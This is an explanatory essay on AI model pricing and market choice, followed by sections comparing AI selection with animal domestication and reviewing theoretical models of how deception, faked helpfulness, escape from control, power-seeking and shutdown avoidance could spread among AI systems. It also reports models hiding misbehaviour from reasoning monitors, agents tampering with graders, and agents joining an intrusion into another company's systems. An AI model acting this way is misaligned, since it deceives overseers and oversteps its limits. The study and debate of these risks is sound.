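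Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, and its *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes Haiku as suited to "high-volume, cost-sensitive work". This seems to concede that most customers don't need the best model. But Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, a guide from when Fable 5 was the newest version, recommends starting with the most intelligent model available. It says a more capable model often gets a job right in fewer steps, which can make the whole job cheaper even though each token costs more. At current prices, Fable is cheaper than Opus for any job it can do with less than half the tokens.

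The guide also describes having a cheaper model do the work and consult an expensive one only to check its plan and results. On a programming test, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser came within 10% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the price.

### When the more expensive model is worth it

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do freelance projects at least as well as the human professionals who were paid to do them. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The newsletter issue *not much happened today* gives 16.1% for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

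Suppose that one attempt at a project costs $60 with Fable and $30 with Opus, based on Fable's tokens costing twice as much and both models using the same number. Fable succeeds 20 percentage points more often, so it is the better choice despite costing $30 more per attempt when a finished project is worth more than $30 ÷ 0.20 = $150.

| Value of a finished project | Average gain per attempt with Fable | Average gain per attempt with Opus |
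|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$18.70 | −$8.70 |
| $150 | $1.95 | $1.95 |
| $500 | $146.50 | $76.50 |
| $1,000 | $353.00 | $183.00 |

If a project is worth less than about $141, neither model is worth using, because both fail too often to cover their costs. On work this hard, the cheaper model, Opus, is therefore the best choice only for the narrow range of projects worth between $141 and $150.

A customer could also rerun Opus whenever it fails. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a finished project would cost an average of $141 with Opus ($30 ÷ 0.213) and $145 with Fable. But someone has to check each attempt, and Opus needs nearly twice as many. If checking costs more than about $2 per attempt, Fable is cheaper. At $20 per check, a finished project costs $194 with Fable and $235 with Opus. Retrying is also less useful than this calculation implies, because a model that fails at a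 project once will often fail at it again.

The Remote Labor Index has the largest gap of the four tests below. The last column uses the same assumed difference of $30 per attempt, although real costs would vary by test.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Value above which Fable is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | $150 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6% | 58.7% | $189 |
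| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | $337 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 49.1% | 45.5% | $833 |

These are the seller's own figures, and the more expensive model doesn't always score higher. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable on the business workflows with 53.9%. Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, less than Opus 5.5, which cost $4 and $20.

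Small differences in general ability can lead to large differences in results on long projects. A Simple Model, a finance website, quotes an estimate from mid-2026 that the leading AI product was only 6% more capable than the one at the 90th percentile. If a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed on 37% of such projects, and one that does so 98.5% of the time will succeed on 22%. On a task with a single step, such as translating a sentence, the difference would be too small to notice.

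### What customers bought in 2025

Demirer and colleagues studied which models customers use, because price lists and test scores don't show how many customers have work hard enough to need the best one. They collected prices and usage, with daily figures from January 2025, from the web pages of OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. They also had daily records of which models each business customer used on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

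The comparison uses an index of intelligence that the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from eight tests of science, mathematics, programming and other skills. GPT-4 scored 0.24 on this index. By December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, and half came from models that scored below 0.44.

How much intelligence customers bought depended on the work. Models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for help improving their search engine rankings, but only $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The low price for legal work is a little surprising, since legal mistakes can be very expensive, but perhaps much of the work was routine, such as sorting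 documents.

More intelligent models cost more on average. Each additional 0.01 on the index went with a price about 3.9% higher, so a model at 0.70 would typically cost 2.8 times as much as one at 0.44. But models with the same score could differ in price by a factor of up to 100. Much of this difference was between closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run, and open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models were almost 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same score.

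Most customers still chose closed models. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index misses some important abilities, or that customers distrust open models because of privacy concerns, weaker brands or poor support. If the first explanation is right, some customers who paid extra were buying intelligence that the index doesn't measure.

### Customers bought better models as prices fell

In January 2025 the median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored 0.30, and by the end of the year it came from one that scored 0.44. The average price per token hardly changed. Input tokens stayed close to $1 per million, and output tokens moved between about $2 and $4. Given the rapid fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues found, customers could have paid much less for the same level of ability, but on average they spent the savings on better models.

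The study's shorter 2026 journal version repeats this finding. The passages quoted in the German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* give the same two scores and conclude that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall". They compare this to the history of personal computers and smartphones, where buyers also got much better products for slightly less money.

Customers readily upgrade to a more intelligent model when it costs little or nothing extra. When Anthropic introduced Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older model fell immediately, by about as much as use of the new one rose. A low price also attracts work that nobody was giving to AI before. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. Total use grew after its release, and it took hardly any customers from other models.

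Customers' preferences may have changed less than the rise in the median suggests, for two reasons. Programmers use more intelligent models than translators do, so if programming's share of the tokens grew during 2025, the median would have risen even if nobody upgraded. Newer models also tend to use more tokens per answer, and a model that uses ten times as many tokens counts ten times as much in these figures, even if it has no more customers.

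### Why estimates of price sensitivity differ

If customers mainly want the cheapest model that will do, a lower price should attract many of them. Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity in three ways, using 32,539 daily observations of open models that several companies offered at different prices.

- Comparing all the models on the same day gives an elasticity of 0.55.
- Comparing only companies that offer the same model gives 1.08.
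- Following each company's price for one model over time, relative to other companies' prices for it, gives 1.11.

The 0.55 estimate is too low because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides much of the effect of price. Any comparison of price and use across different models has this problem. The other estimates avoid it because they compare companies that host the same open model.

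But even an elasticity of 1.11 doesn't mean that cheaper AI leads to higher total spending. Suppose two companies each sell 100 million tokens a day from the same open model. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 111 million, but 8 million of the extra tokens go to customers who left its rival, and only 3 million are new use. If both had cut their prices, neither would have taken customers from the other, and each would have sold 103 million. The elasticity is 1.1 for one company but only 0.3 for the market. These numbers are invented, but Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is well below their estimates. OpenRouter's software increases this switching, because it often sends requests to a cheaper company automatically.

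The figures for a whole year are very different. Analysts at the consulting firm Bain found that the price of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450%, according to Fortune (2026), so spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. If lower prices had caused all of the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But the models also improved, agents began to use many more tokens per task, and more companies adopted AI. Bain's analysts think companies felt compelled to upgrade rather than keep their old models and save the money.

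The long-run effect of price is probably somewhere between these extremes, since companies need time to reorganise work. The journal version of the study, as quoted in *KI ist anders*, gives the example of a hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis and must change its procedures, get approval from regulators, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Unlike the working paper's abstract, the shorter version's doesn't mention price elasticity, because Demirer and colleagues now concentrate on supply, prices and differences between models.

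### The rise of cheap open models

In 2025 it seemed that open models might never get more than a limited share of the market. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, where several of them worked. They could see each request's model, time, token count and billing country, but not its text. Open models' share grew during the year to about a third of all tokens, and the researchers thought it had settled at roughly 30%. Demirer and colleagues found that the share varied more, rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December.

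The share has risen a lot since then. On one service that developers use to compare models, it went from 34% in January 2026 to about 65% in June, according to A Simple Model, which cites the news site The Information. Many of the most popular open models are Chinese. Their share of OpenRouter's weekly tokens was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues found. In one week of July 2026, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, according to The Next Web.

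Large companies use Chinese models too. The research firm IDC surveyed 260 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 47% said they used a Chinese model for at least one purpose. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built one of its own models from the Chinese model Kimi. According to the website State of AI, Mike Saeks of Cursor told the Wall Street Journal that using a frontier model for ordinary work is "like driving a Lamborghini to go to the grocery store". But the companies in the Journal's article mostly kept their contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic and sent only their simpler work to cheaper models.

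A large share of the tokens can be a small share of the money. If open models handle 65% of the tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, customers spend 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065 on open models for every 0.35 they spend on closed ones, so closed models receive 84% of the money.

### Who pays for better models

The figures for tokens support the objection from cost. Most work needs only a moderately intelligent model, and customers seem to know this. Ara Khazarian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies were starting to treat tokens as a commodity, like salt or wheat, instead of rushing to buy the best models. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had already described a split between everyday AI and frontier AI, which it said was concentrated among a few technology-heavy companies that can afford it.

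Spending and revenue figures support the objection less. American companies expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). That figure covers all kinds of AI, not just the best models. Anthropic, which sells no open models, reported in May that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. A few customers with very valuable work can pay for a better model even if most customers never use it.

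Competition also pushes companies to improve their best models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at one price or another rose from two to eight over three years. It also found that the total number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. A company that stops improving its models soon loses its customers. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of the tokens, and none of them had existed that February.

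A company with the best model can't charge extra for it for long. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work, at 40% of Fable 5.1's price per token. Competitors can also build small models that imitate the best ones. The company therefore has to keep building better models to keep charging high prices. The best models might never earn back what they cost, because cheaper models with similar abilities arrive too soon.

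Investors are betting on the more optimistic outcome. In 2026, they paid prices that valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates how much revenue the two companies would need in ten years to justify those prices. If investors want a return of 15% a year and 25% of revenue is eventually kept as cash, the companies would need $2.79 trillion a year between them. With a 10% return and 40% of revenue kept, they would need $733 billion. Between 2026 and 2030, OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in, according to the Financial Times.

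Companies seem unlikely to earn that much from everyday work that a cheap open model can do. Peterson suggests they may have other plans, such as taking a share of the sales of drugs their models help to discover. An AI company that earned its money this way would have less reason to care about the price of intelligence per token, and might even keep its best models for itself.

Investors could still lose patience. According to Fortune, Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion in bonds for building data centres could be at risk if token prices fall too far. So the market may at some point stop paying for more intelligence. It doesn't seem to have reached that point yet, since customers keep moving to better models and AI still fails at more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

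### What one marketplace leaves out

Nearly all of the evidence on which models customers use comes from OpenRouter, so the studies by Demirer and Aubakirova confirm each other less than independent studies would. The marketplace handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure service handled in a single quarter.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies. Programming accounts for nearly half of the tokens and role-play for another 15% or so, a mix that is unlikely to match the rest of the economy. OpenRouter also charges a fee of about 5%, so a large company that mainly wants one closed model can save money by buying directly from the model's developer. This probably makes closed models look less popular than they are. On the other hand, companies that run open models on their own computers don't appear in the data either.

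In the Azure records, which include more established companies, most tokens also came from models well below the best available. But Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models during the study, so its customers had fewer to choose from. More than half of the companies used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. Many customers were therefore not matching each task to the cheapest adequate model. They may have picked a model once and kept it because choosing again takes effort.

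These records exclude models that companies use only internally, such as the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so the most capable systems may not appear in market data.

### Why a few very capable systems could still matter

OpenAI's agents used 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, equal to about 0.13% of the tokens OpenRouter handled in 2025 and too few to show up in any of these market shares. A system's share of tokens is a poor guide to its effect on the world.

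Anthropic evidently thinks that even one customer could do a lot of damage with its best model, Fable 5.2. It warns that people could misuse the model to launch widespread cyberattacks or build biological weapons. It therefore sends many requests on these subjects to less capable models, although the customer is willing to pay for the better one.

How much a few very capable systems could do also depends on how far ahead they are. If an open model catches up within months, governments and companies could use thousands of copies of it to find and fix the weaknesses that a more capable system would exploit. This works less well if an attacker needs only one weakness that the cheaper models can't find. It also fails if the more capable system can do lasting harm before the open model catches up.

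Cheap models could make a very capable one more powerful. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand other agents on one project, and recommends the cheaper Sonnet for such supporting work. A superintelligence that had to pay for computing would have the same reason as any other customer to use cheap models for routine tasks. It would need more expensive computing only to decide what those models should do.

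## Selection under human control: domestic animals and AI models

Customers' choices help determine which AI models companies keep running and what kind they build next. People have selected animals in a similar way for more than 10,000 years. They could have bred livestock to be cleverer, but they mostly bred for other traits.

### What breeding did to animals' brains

Farmers wanted animals that tolerated handling and produced plenty of meat, milk or wool. A cow that could work out how to open a gate was a nuisance for them. The zoologist Dieter Kruska estimated that, allowing for body size, pigs' brains are about 34% smaller than those of wild boar, dogs' brains about 29% smaller than those of wolves, and sheep's brains about 24% smaller than those of mouflon, their wild relatives. For laboratory rats, the difference is only about 8%.

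One likely reason domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild ancestors is that farmers feed them and keep predators away, so a large brain benefits the animal less while still using energy. Selection for docility may also matter. Balcarcel and colleagues (2021) found that among cattle, dairy breeds, which people handle every day, have the smallest brains. Fighting cattle, which breeders select for aggression, came closest to the wild aurochs in brain size. Breeding for meat could also explain part of the difference, since a pig with more muscle and fat doesn't need a correspondingly larger brain.

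Foxes in Siberia don't fit this pattern. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding tame farm foxes by letting only those least afraid of people reproduce. Their descendants wag their tails and seek out human company. Belyaev's group later bred a second line for aggression towards people. Hecht and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 30 male foxes from the tame line, the aggressive line and ordinary farm foxes. The tame foxes' brains had not shrunk. Both the tame and aggressive lines had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, than the ordinary foxes.

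The fox result is evidence that breeding for tameness doesn't have to shrink the brain. But the ordinary foxes' ancestors had already lived on fur farms for decades, so their brains may have shrunk before the experiment began. Research on mink suggests that captivity affects brain size. Pohle and colleagues (2023) measured the skulls of American mink whose ancestors had escaped from European fur farms. Within about 50 generations, the escaped populations had regained nearly all the brain size that their farmed ancestors had lost.

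A smaller brain doesn't make an animal worse at everything, and dogs, for example, are very good at following human gestures. But when Monique Udell (2015) gave animals a closed container with food inside, 8 of 10 wolves opened it, compared with only 1 of 20 dogs. The dogs spent more time looking at the person nearby. For a dog, getting a human to help is usually a good strategy, and dogs now vastly outnumber wolves. People fed the dogs and decided which would breed, so the traits that spread were mostly ones people liked.

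### Hendrycks's argument and the reply from domestication

AI companies also decide which of their products to copy, but competition may limit their choices. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that rivalry between companies and between armed forces will produce AI systems that deceive people and gain power. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI has all of these, since developers build many systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

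In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second group of agents has more options and will generally do better. Companies that employ people to check every decision will also lose to companies that save money by removing those people. Hendrycks calls the resulting traits "selfishness". An AI could be selfish in this sense without any feelings about itself, as long as its behaviour helps it spread with little regard for humans. The change could be fast, because many generations of AI could pass in minutes.

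The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The selfish machine?* (2025) that this kind of selection is closer to domestication. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more people direct it with foresight, that developers and customers can favour obedient, unaggressive AI, and that even a highly competitive market won't necessarily reward selfishness. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI that had "gone feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* discusses the paper and reprints its abstract.

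The history of farming supports Boudry and Friederich up to a point. Farmers competed with one another for thousands of years, and their animals became tamer. But domestication makes animals suit their owners, which doesn't necessarily make them safe for everybody. Farmers have a strong reason to breed calm bulls because a dangerous bull is most likely to hurt its owner, whereas an AI that cheats on its owner's behalf hurts someone else. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs and fighting bulls when they wanted aggression, and armed forces might want it in AI.

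### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. For example, programs might copy themselves from one computer to another, and the ones hardest to delete would become more common.

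Boudry and Friederich had drawn much the same line between domestic and feral AI. The disagreement is over whether breeders can stay in control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues point out that animal breeders chose traits such as yield, which had no effect on people's ability to control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, so each improvement could make the next generation better at deceiving its developers and escaping.

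The best reason to doubt that domestic animals are a good guide to AI is that no one has ever bred an animal to be more intelligent than humans, as the science blog The NESS (2026) notes. Breeders did select some dogs for skills that take intelligence, such as herding, and those dogs still obey their handlers. But all domestic animals are far less capable than the AI that people worry about.

Müller and colleagues also argue that AI could do great harm without superior intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain and only five genes, yet it makes many of the mammals it infects aggressive, so they spread it by biting. A self-copying program might similarly take resources that people need. Rabies is a good example of harm without intelligence, but not of dominance. The virus has never determined what happens to humanity, and many countries have nearly eliminated it in dogs by vaccinating them.

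Their paper also warns that imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that help AI systems escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They therefore want humans to have complete, central control over AI reproduction.

Boudry answered in a commentary in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that he agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that this principle tends to ignore the harm of rejecting a technology. His example is countries that gave up nuclear power and burned more fossil fuel instead.

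The two sides also disagree about how much breeders need to understand. Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, since nobody will understand their inner workings. Boudry replies that dog breeders did this for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison is fair as far as understanding goes, but a capable AI, unlike a puppy, might work out what people are selecting for and act tame until it has been chosen.

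Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He also offers some reassurance from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. If feral AI appeared, he thinks people would need domesticated AI to hunt it down.

In practice, breeding and an ecosystem may be hard to distinguish. Thousands of developers download open models, modify them and pass them on. Each developer controls a few copies, but nobody controls the whole population. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction until someone makes it measurable.

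### When AI systems design their own successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models how selection would work if AI systems designed the next generation and people decided how much computing each system got. People can't choose which designs an AI proposes, but they can refuse to run them. An AI's fitness in this model is the amount of computing that people allot to its descendants, so intelligence raises fitness only if people reward it.

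In biology, if offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness cannot fall. In each generation it rises by the variance in fitness (a measure of how much individuals differ) divided by the average. Suppose half the population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5 to 2.5 in the next generation, when the fitter type makes up three quarters of the population.

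This result does not hold when offspring differ greatly from their parents, as an AI's successors might. In Harris's simplest example, each AI designs only one successor, which is less fit than its designer. People have no better AI to run, so average fitness keeps falling.

Early success can also be misleading. Suppose one AI has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while a second AI and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The first line is twice as large as the second after one generation, but the two are equal after two generations, and the second is 256 times as large after ten. Long-run success depends on the whole line of descendants, so an AI that designs good successors can beat one that is more useful today.

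Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest level the designs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy only makes copies of itself, so bad successors can't make a good design disappear. If locked copies with a fitness of 3 start as 1% of a population and the rest have a fitness of 2, the locked copies become the majority after 12 generations and make up about 97% after 20. Companies could roughly meet the locking condition by keeping old models and going back to them when a new one disappoints.

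Under these conditions, the locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. The ability to design better successors helps an AI's lineage spread only while there are still better designs to find that people will reward. After that, copying without changes works just as well. If fitness has no upper limit, unfit designs can remain a large share of the population even as average fitness becomes very high.

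### How deception can spread along with ability

Suppose people judge AI systems partly by talking to them. A system could then gain computing power by being useful or by giving a false impression. Harris adds the two contributions and assumes that they evolve independently. If the best reachable designs can gain 6 units of fitness through ability and 3 through deception, the highest possible fitness is 9, and only an AI that maximizes both can reach it.

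| AI | Ability | Deception | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able, deceptive | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Most able, honest | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Most able, deceptive | 6 | 3 | 9 |

In this invented example, the less able deceptive AI gets more computing power than the most able honest AI. If the honest and deceptive versions of the most able AI start in equal numbers, the honest one falls below 2% of their combined number after ten generations, even if nobody wants a deceptive AI.

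Harris's model answers Boudry's argument that a language model doesn't really deceive because its future spread doesn't depend on whether its deception works. That may be true of a single conversation. But if companies keep the training methods that produce well-rated models, and people give higher ratings to models that mislead them, deception affects which kinds of model spread.

The conclusion depends on deception earning a reward. If people usually caught deceivers and stopped running them, deception would reduce fitness and honesty would spread. Harris suggests allotting computing by objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the pressure to deceive human judges, though AI systems could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. High average fitness doesn't guarantee safety either if a single bad system could cause a catastrophe.

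### When helping humans protects an AI lineage

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a model in which AI lineages compete to spread. A lineage is a line of AI models in which later ones are built from, or by, earlier ones. Each running copy either spends some of its resources on a service to humans or puts everything into making more copies. Helping is a disadvantage in normal times, and a healthier human population benefits all lineages, including those that don't help.

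Helping people can still benefit an AI lineage because copies of the same AI share software and infrastructure, so they can all fail together. Helping leaves the lineage slightly worse off in every normal period, but it lets the lineage survive these rare failures if people then restore mainly the copies that helped them.

For example, suppose that a failure occurs in 2% of training and use cycles, and that helping takes 10% of a copy's resources. People restore every copy that helped and no others, and the AI can't restore itself. The table compares lineages after 50 cycles, one of which had a failure.

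| Share of copies that help humans | Size compared with the most successful lineage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 8% |

The lineage that never helps dies out in the failure, while the one that always helps survives it but grows too slowly the rest of the time. Selection therefore favours a lineage in which a fifth of the copies help, even though people identify the helpers perfectly.

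Two thresholds determine whether selection favours any help at all. The first is for how accurately people direct their support. With these figures, they must restore more than about 86% of helpful copies and fewer than about 14% of the others. Below that accuracy, unhelpful copies get so much support anyway that the extra support a copy gains by helping doesn't make up for what it loses.

The second threshold is the AI's capacity to restore itself. Once this reaches about 20% of what humans provide, selection favours not helping, however accurate people are. The thresholds also affect each other. If the AI's capacity is 10% of the human level, people need an accuracy of about 93% instead of 86%.

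Greater autonomy can therefore remove an AI's reason to help people long before it becomes fully independent. This could happen suddenly. Suppose an AI can spend its resources on helping people or on its own backup systems. If backups protect it better with the same resources, selection favors spending everything on backups. Autonomy can also grow relative to human support without new technology, if more AI systems have to share a limited amount of that support.

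People might also stop directing their support carefully. Checking which AI systems are helpful takes effort, and people who don't check still share the benefits. Lo and Zhao find that selection among humans can then remove the careful behaviour the arrangement depends on. Even if AI systems keep helping to some extent, their help may be too little for humans to survive as AI becomes more abundant. But in Lo and Zhao's model, an AI population that can't restore itself can't drive humans to extinction, because it declines when humans do.

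The model's results may be too pessimistic for today's AI. People run AI models mainly because customers pay for their help, so helping brings in resources in normal times as well as after a failure. In the example, if people are 95% accurate, rewards worth about 11% of a copy's normal resources would be enough for selection to favour full helpfulness. But customers pay for what benefits them, which may harm other people.

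### Punishing AI systems that don't help

Lo and Zhao also examine what happens when people restrict the spread of AI systems that seem unhelpful. An AI can respond by helping, by only appearing to help, or by escaping to places where people have no control. In their example, people make mistakes 10% of the time. Helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, appearing to help reduces it by 15%, and escaping reduces it by 20%.

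Real help is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of an AI's growth. Below that range, an AI does better by ignoring the penalty. Above it, helpful systems lose so much from being punished by mistake that faking helpfulness becomes the better strategy. Müller and colleagues argued that imperfect control selects most strongly for escape. In this model, whether it does depends on how severely people punish and how much an AI gives up to escape, so imperfect control can still work.

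AI systems already show signs of learning to satisfy an evaluator without behaving as intended. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. In an OpenAI test in 2026, about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Harris's hope for objective tests seems fragile if AI systems can interfere with the tests.

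Control also has to last. If people stop favouring helpful systems altogether, and helping reduces growth by 5% per AI generation, a fully helpful lineage falls to about 8% of its former size relative to an unhelpful one after 50 AI generations, which this example takes to be one human generation.

### Whether either model favours intelligence

Selection does not favour intelligence as such in either model. Harris's AI systems become more capable only if people give more computing to the capable ones. If people instead rewarded the cheapest adequate systems, AI would become cheaper rather than more capable, just as cows became placid because farmers bred them for it. Many customers do pay for more ability, so the market probably favours more intelligence for now.

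Lo and Zhao's model doesn't include intelligence, but greater intelligence would probably change the numbers in it. A more intelligent AI might find it easier to repair itself, fake helpfulness or escape. In their example, if faking help took no more resources than real help, no penalty would let helpful systems outcompete all the others. Intelligence could therefore change which behaviour selection favours, even if nobody was selecting for the new behaviour.

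Both models leave out a lot. The systems in Harris's model don't communicate or respond to what people do, and Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody knows how often AI lineages would suffer shared failures, or how many resources they would need to fake being helpful.

### Does a drive to dominate come from evolution?

An AI that can deceive people might have no interest in ruling them. In the *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator", the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our primate ancestors used their intelligence to gain status. Intelligence is only a means of reaching goals. Natural selection produced the survival instinct and the urge to dominate. AI has not gone through natural selection, so it can serve whatever goals people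 give it.

Zador and LeCun point out that orangutans are intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The Siberian foxes are further evidence that ability and temperament can vary independently. Breeders made one line friendly and the other hostile, and both ended up with more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes. AI developers probably have some similar influence over their systems' temperament.

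Boudry also distinguishes an animal's goals, which are lasting drives tied to keeping itself alive, from an AI's goals, which are narrow targets that people set for particular tasks. If nobody asks an AI anything, he says, it will "just sit there impassively until the end of time." This describes a chatbot well, but it is less true of agents that work towards a goal for hours or days. Although the agents in the OpenAI test had no evolved survival instinct, about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face.

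### How far the argument from power reaches

Most people who worry about AI takeover argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI could seek it without inheriting an urge to dominate. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being switched off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

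Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the argument that they will. The paper treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. If one choice keeps open every option that another does, and more, an agent loses nothing by taking it and may gain. We can then predict the agent's likely choice without knowing its goals.

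But often neither choice gives more power in this sense. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can press one of two buttons. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and makes the other nine equally likely. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should press the first button, which rules that outcome out. An agent that only wants one outcome should press the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. We can't say which button gives more power, or which one an AI would choose, without knowing the goal.

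Tarsney thinks the argument predicts behaviour much better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Nearly every goal is easier to reach from that position. The argument is much less predictive in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. The agents in Tarsney's analysis also have goals picked more or less at random, whereas developers try to choose an AI's goals.

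Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals, and an agent that pursues some power won't necessarily pursue enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people reach their goals, but they don't rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires an AI that cares so little about the harm that it would accept disempowering everyone.

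Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that many writers cite as proof that AI will resist being shut down. The theorem relies on counting the states an agent could end up in. Suppose that shutdown leads to one final state and staying on leads to five, and that an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the six. Then five out of six agents will want to stay on. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states, the same reasoning implies that about 95% of agents will choose to count sheep forever. A sensible agent would see that these states are all much the same, so the number of them doesn't predict what it will choose. Counting states therefore doesn't predict how it will behave when it faces shutdown either.

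This is a good objection to the theorem, but Russell's point about coffee doesn't depend on counting. An AI with an unfinished task has some reason to avoid shutdown, and the strength of that reason depends on its other values. Thorstad thinks language models have enough other values to keep that reason weak. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is only weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question may differ from what it does during a long task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems show that AI can overstep limits in pursuit of an assigned goal, though breaking into one company's computers is very far from trying to disempower humanity.

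Seeking great power would usually be a poor choice for an AI model with many equally capable rivals and owners who can switch it off. A superintelligence far ahead of everyone else might have a real chance of near-absolute power, and Tarsney finds the argument strongest in this case. Developers could select AI models for obedience and watch them behave well for years, but those models, like dogs, would never have had a real chance to take such power.

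## How tractors displaced horses, and whether AI could displace people the same way

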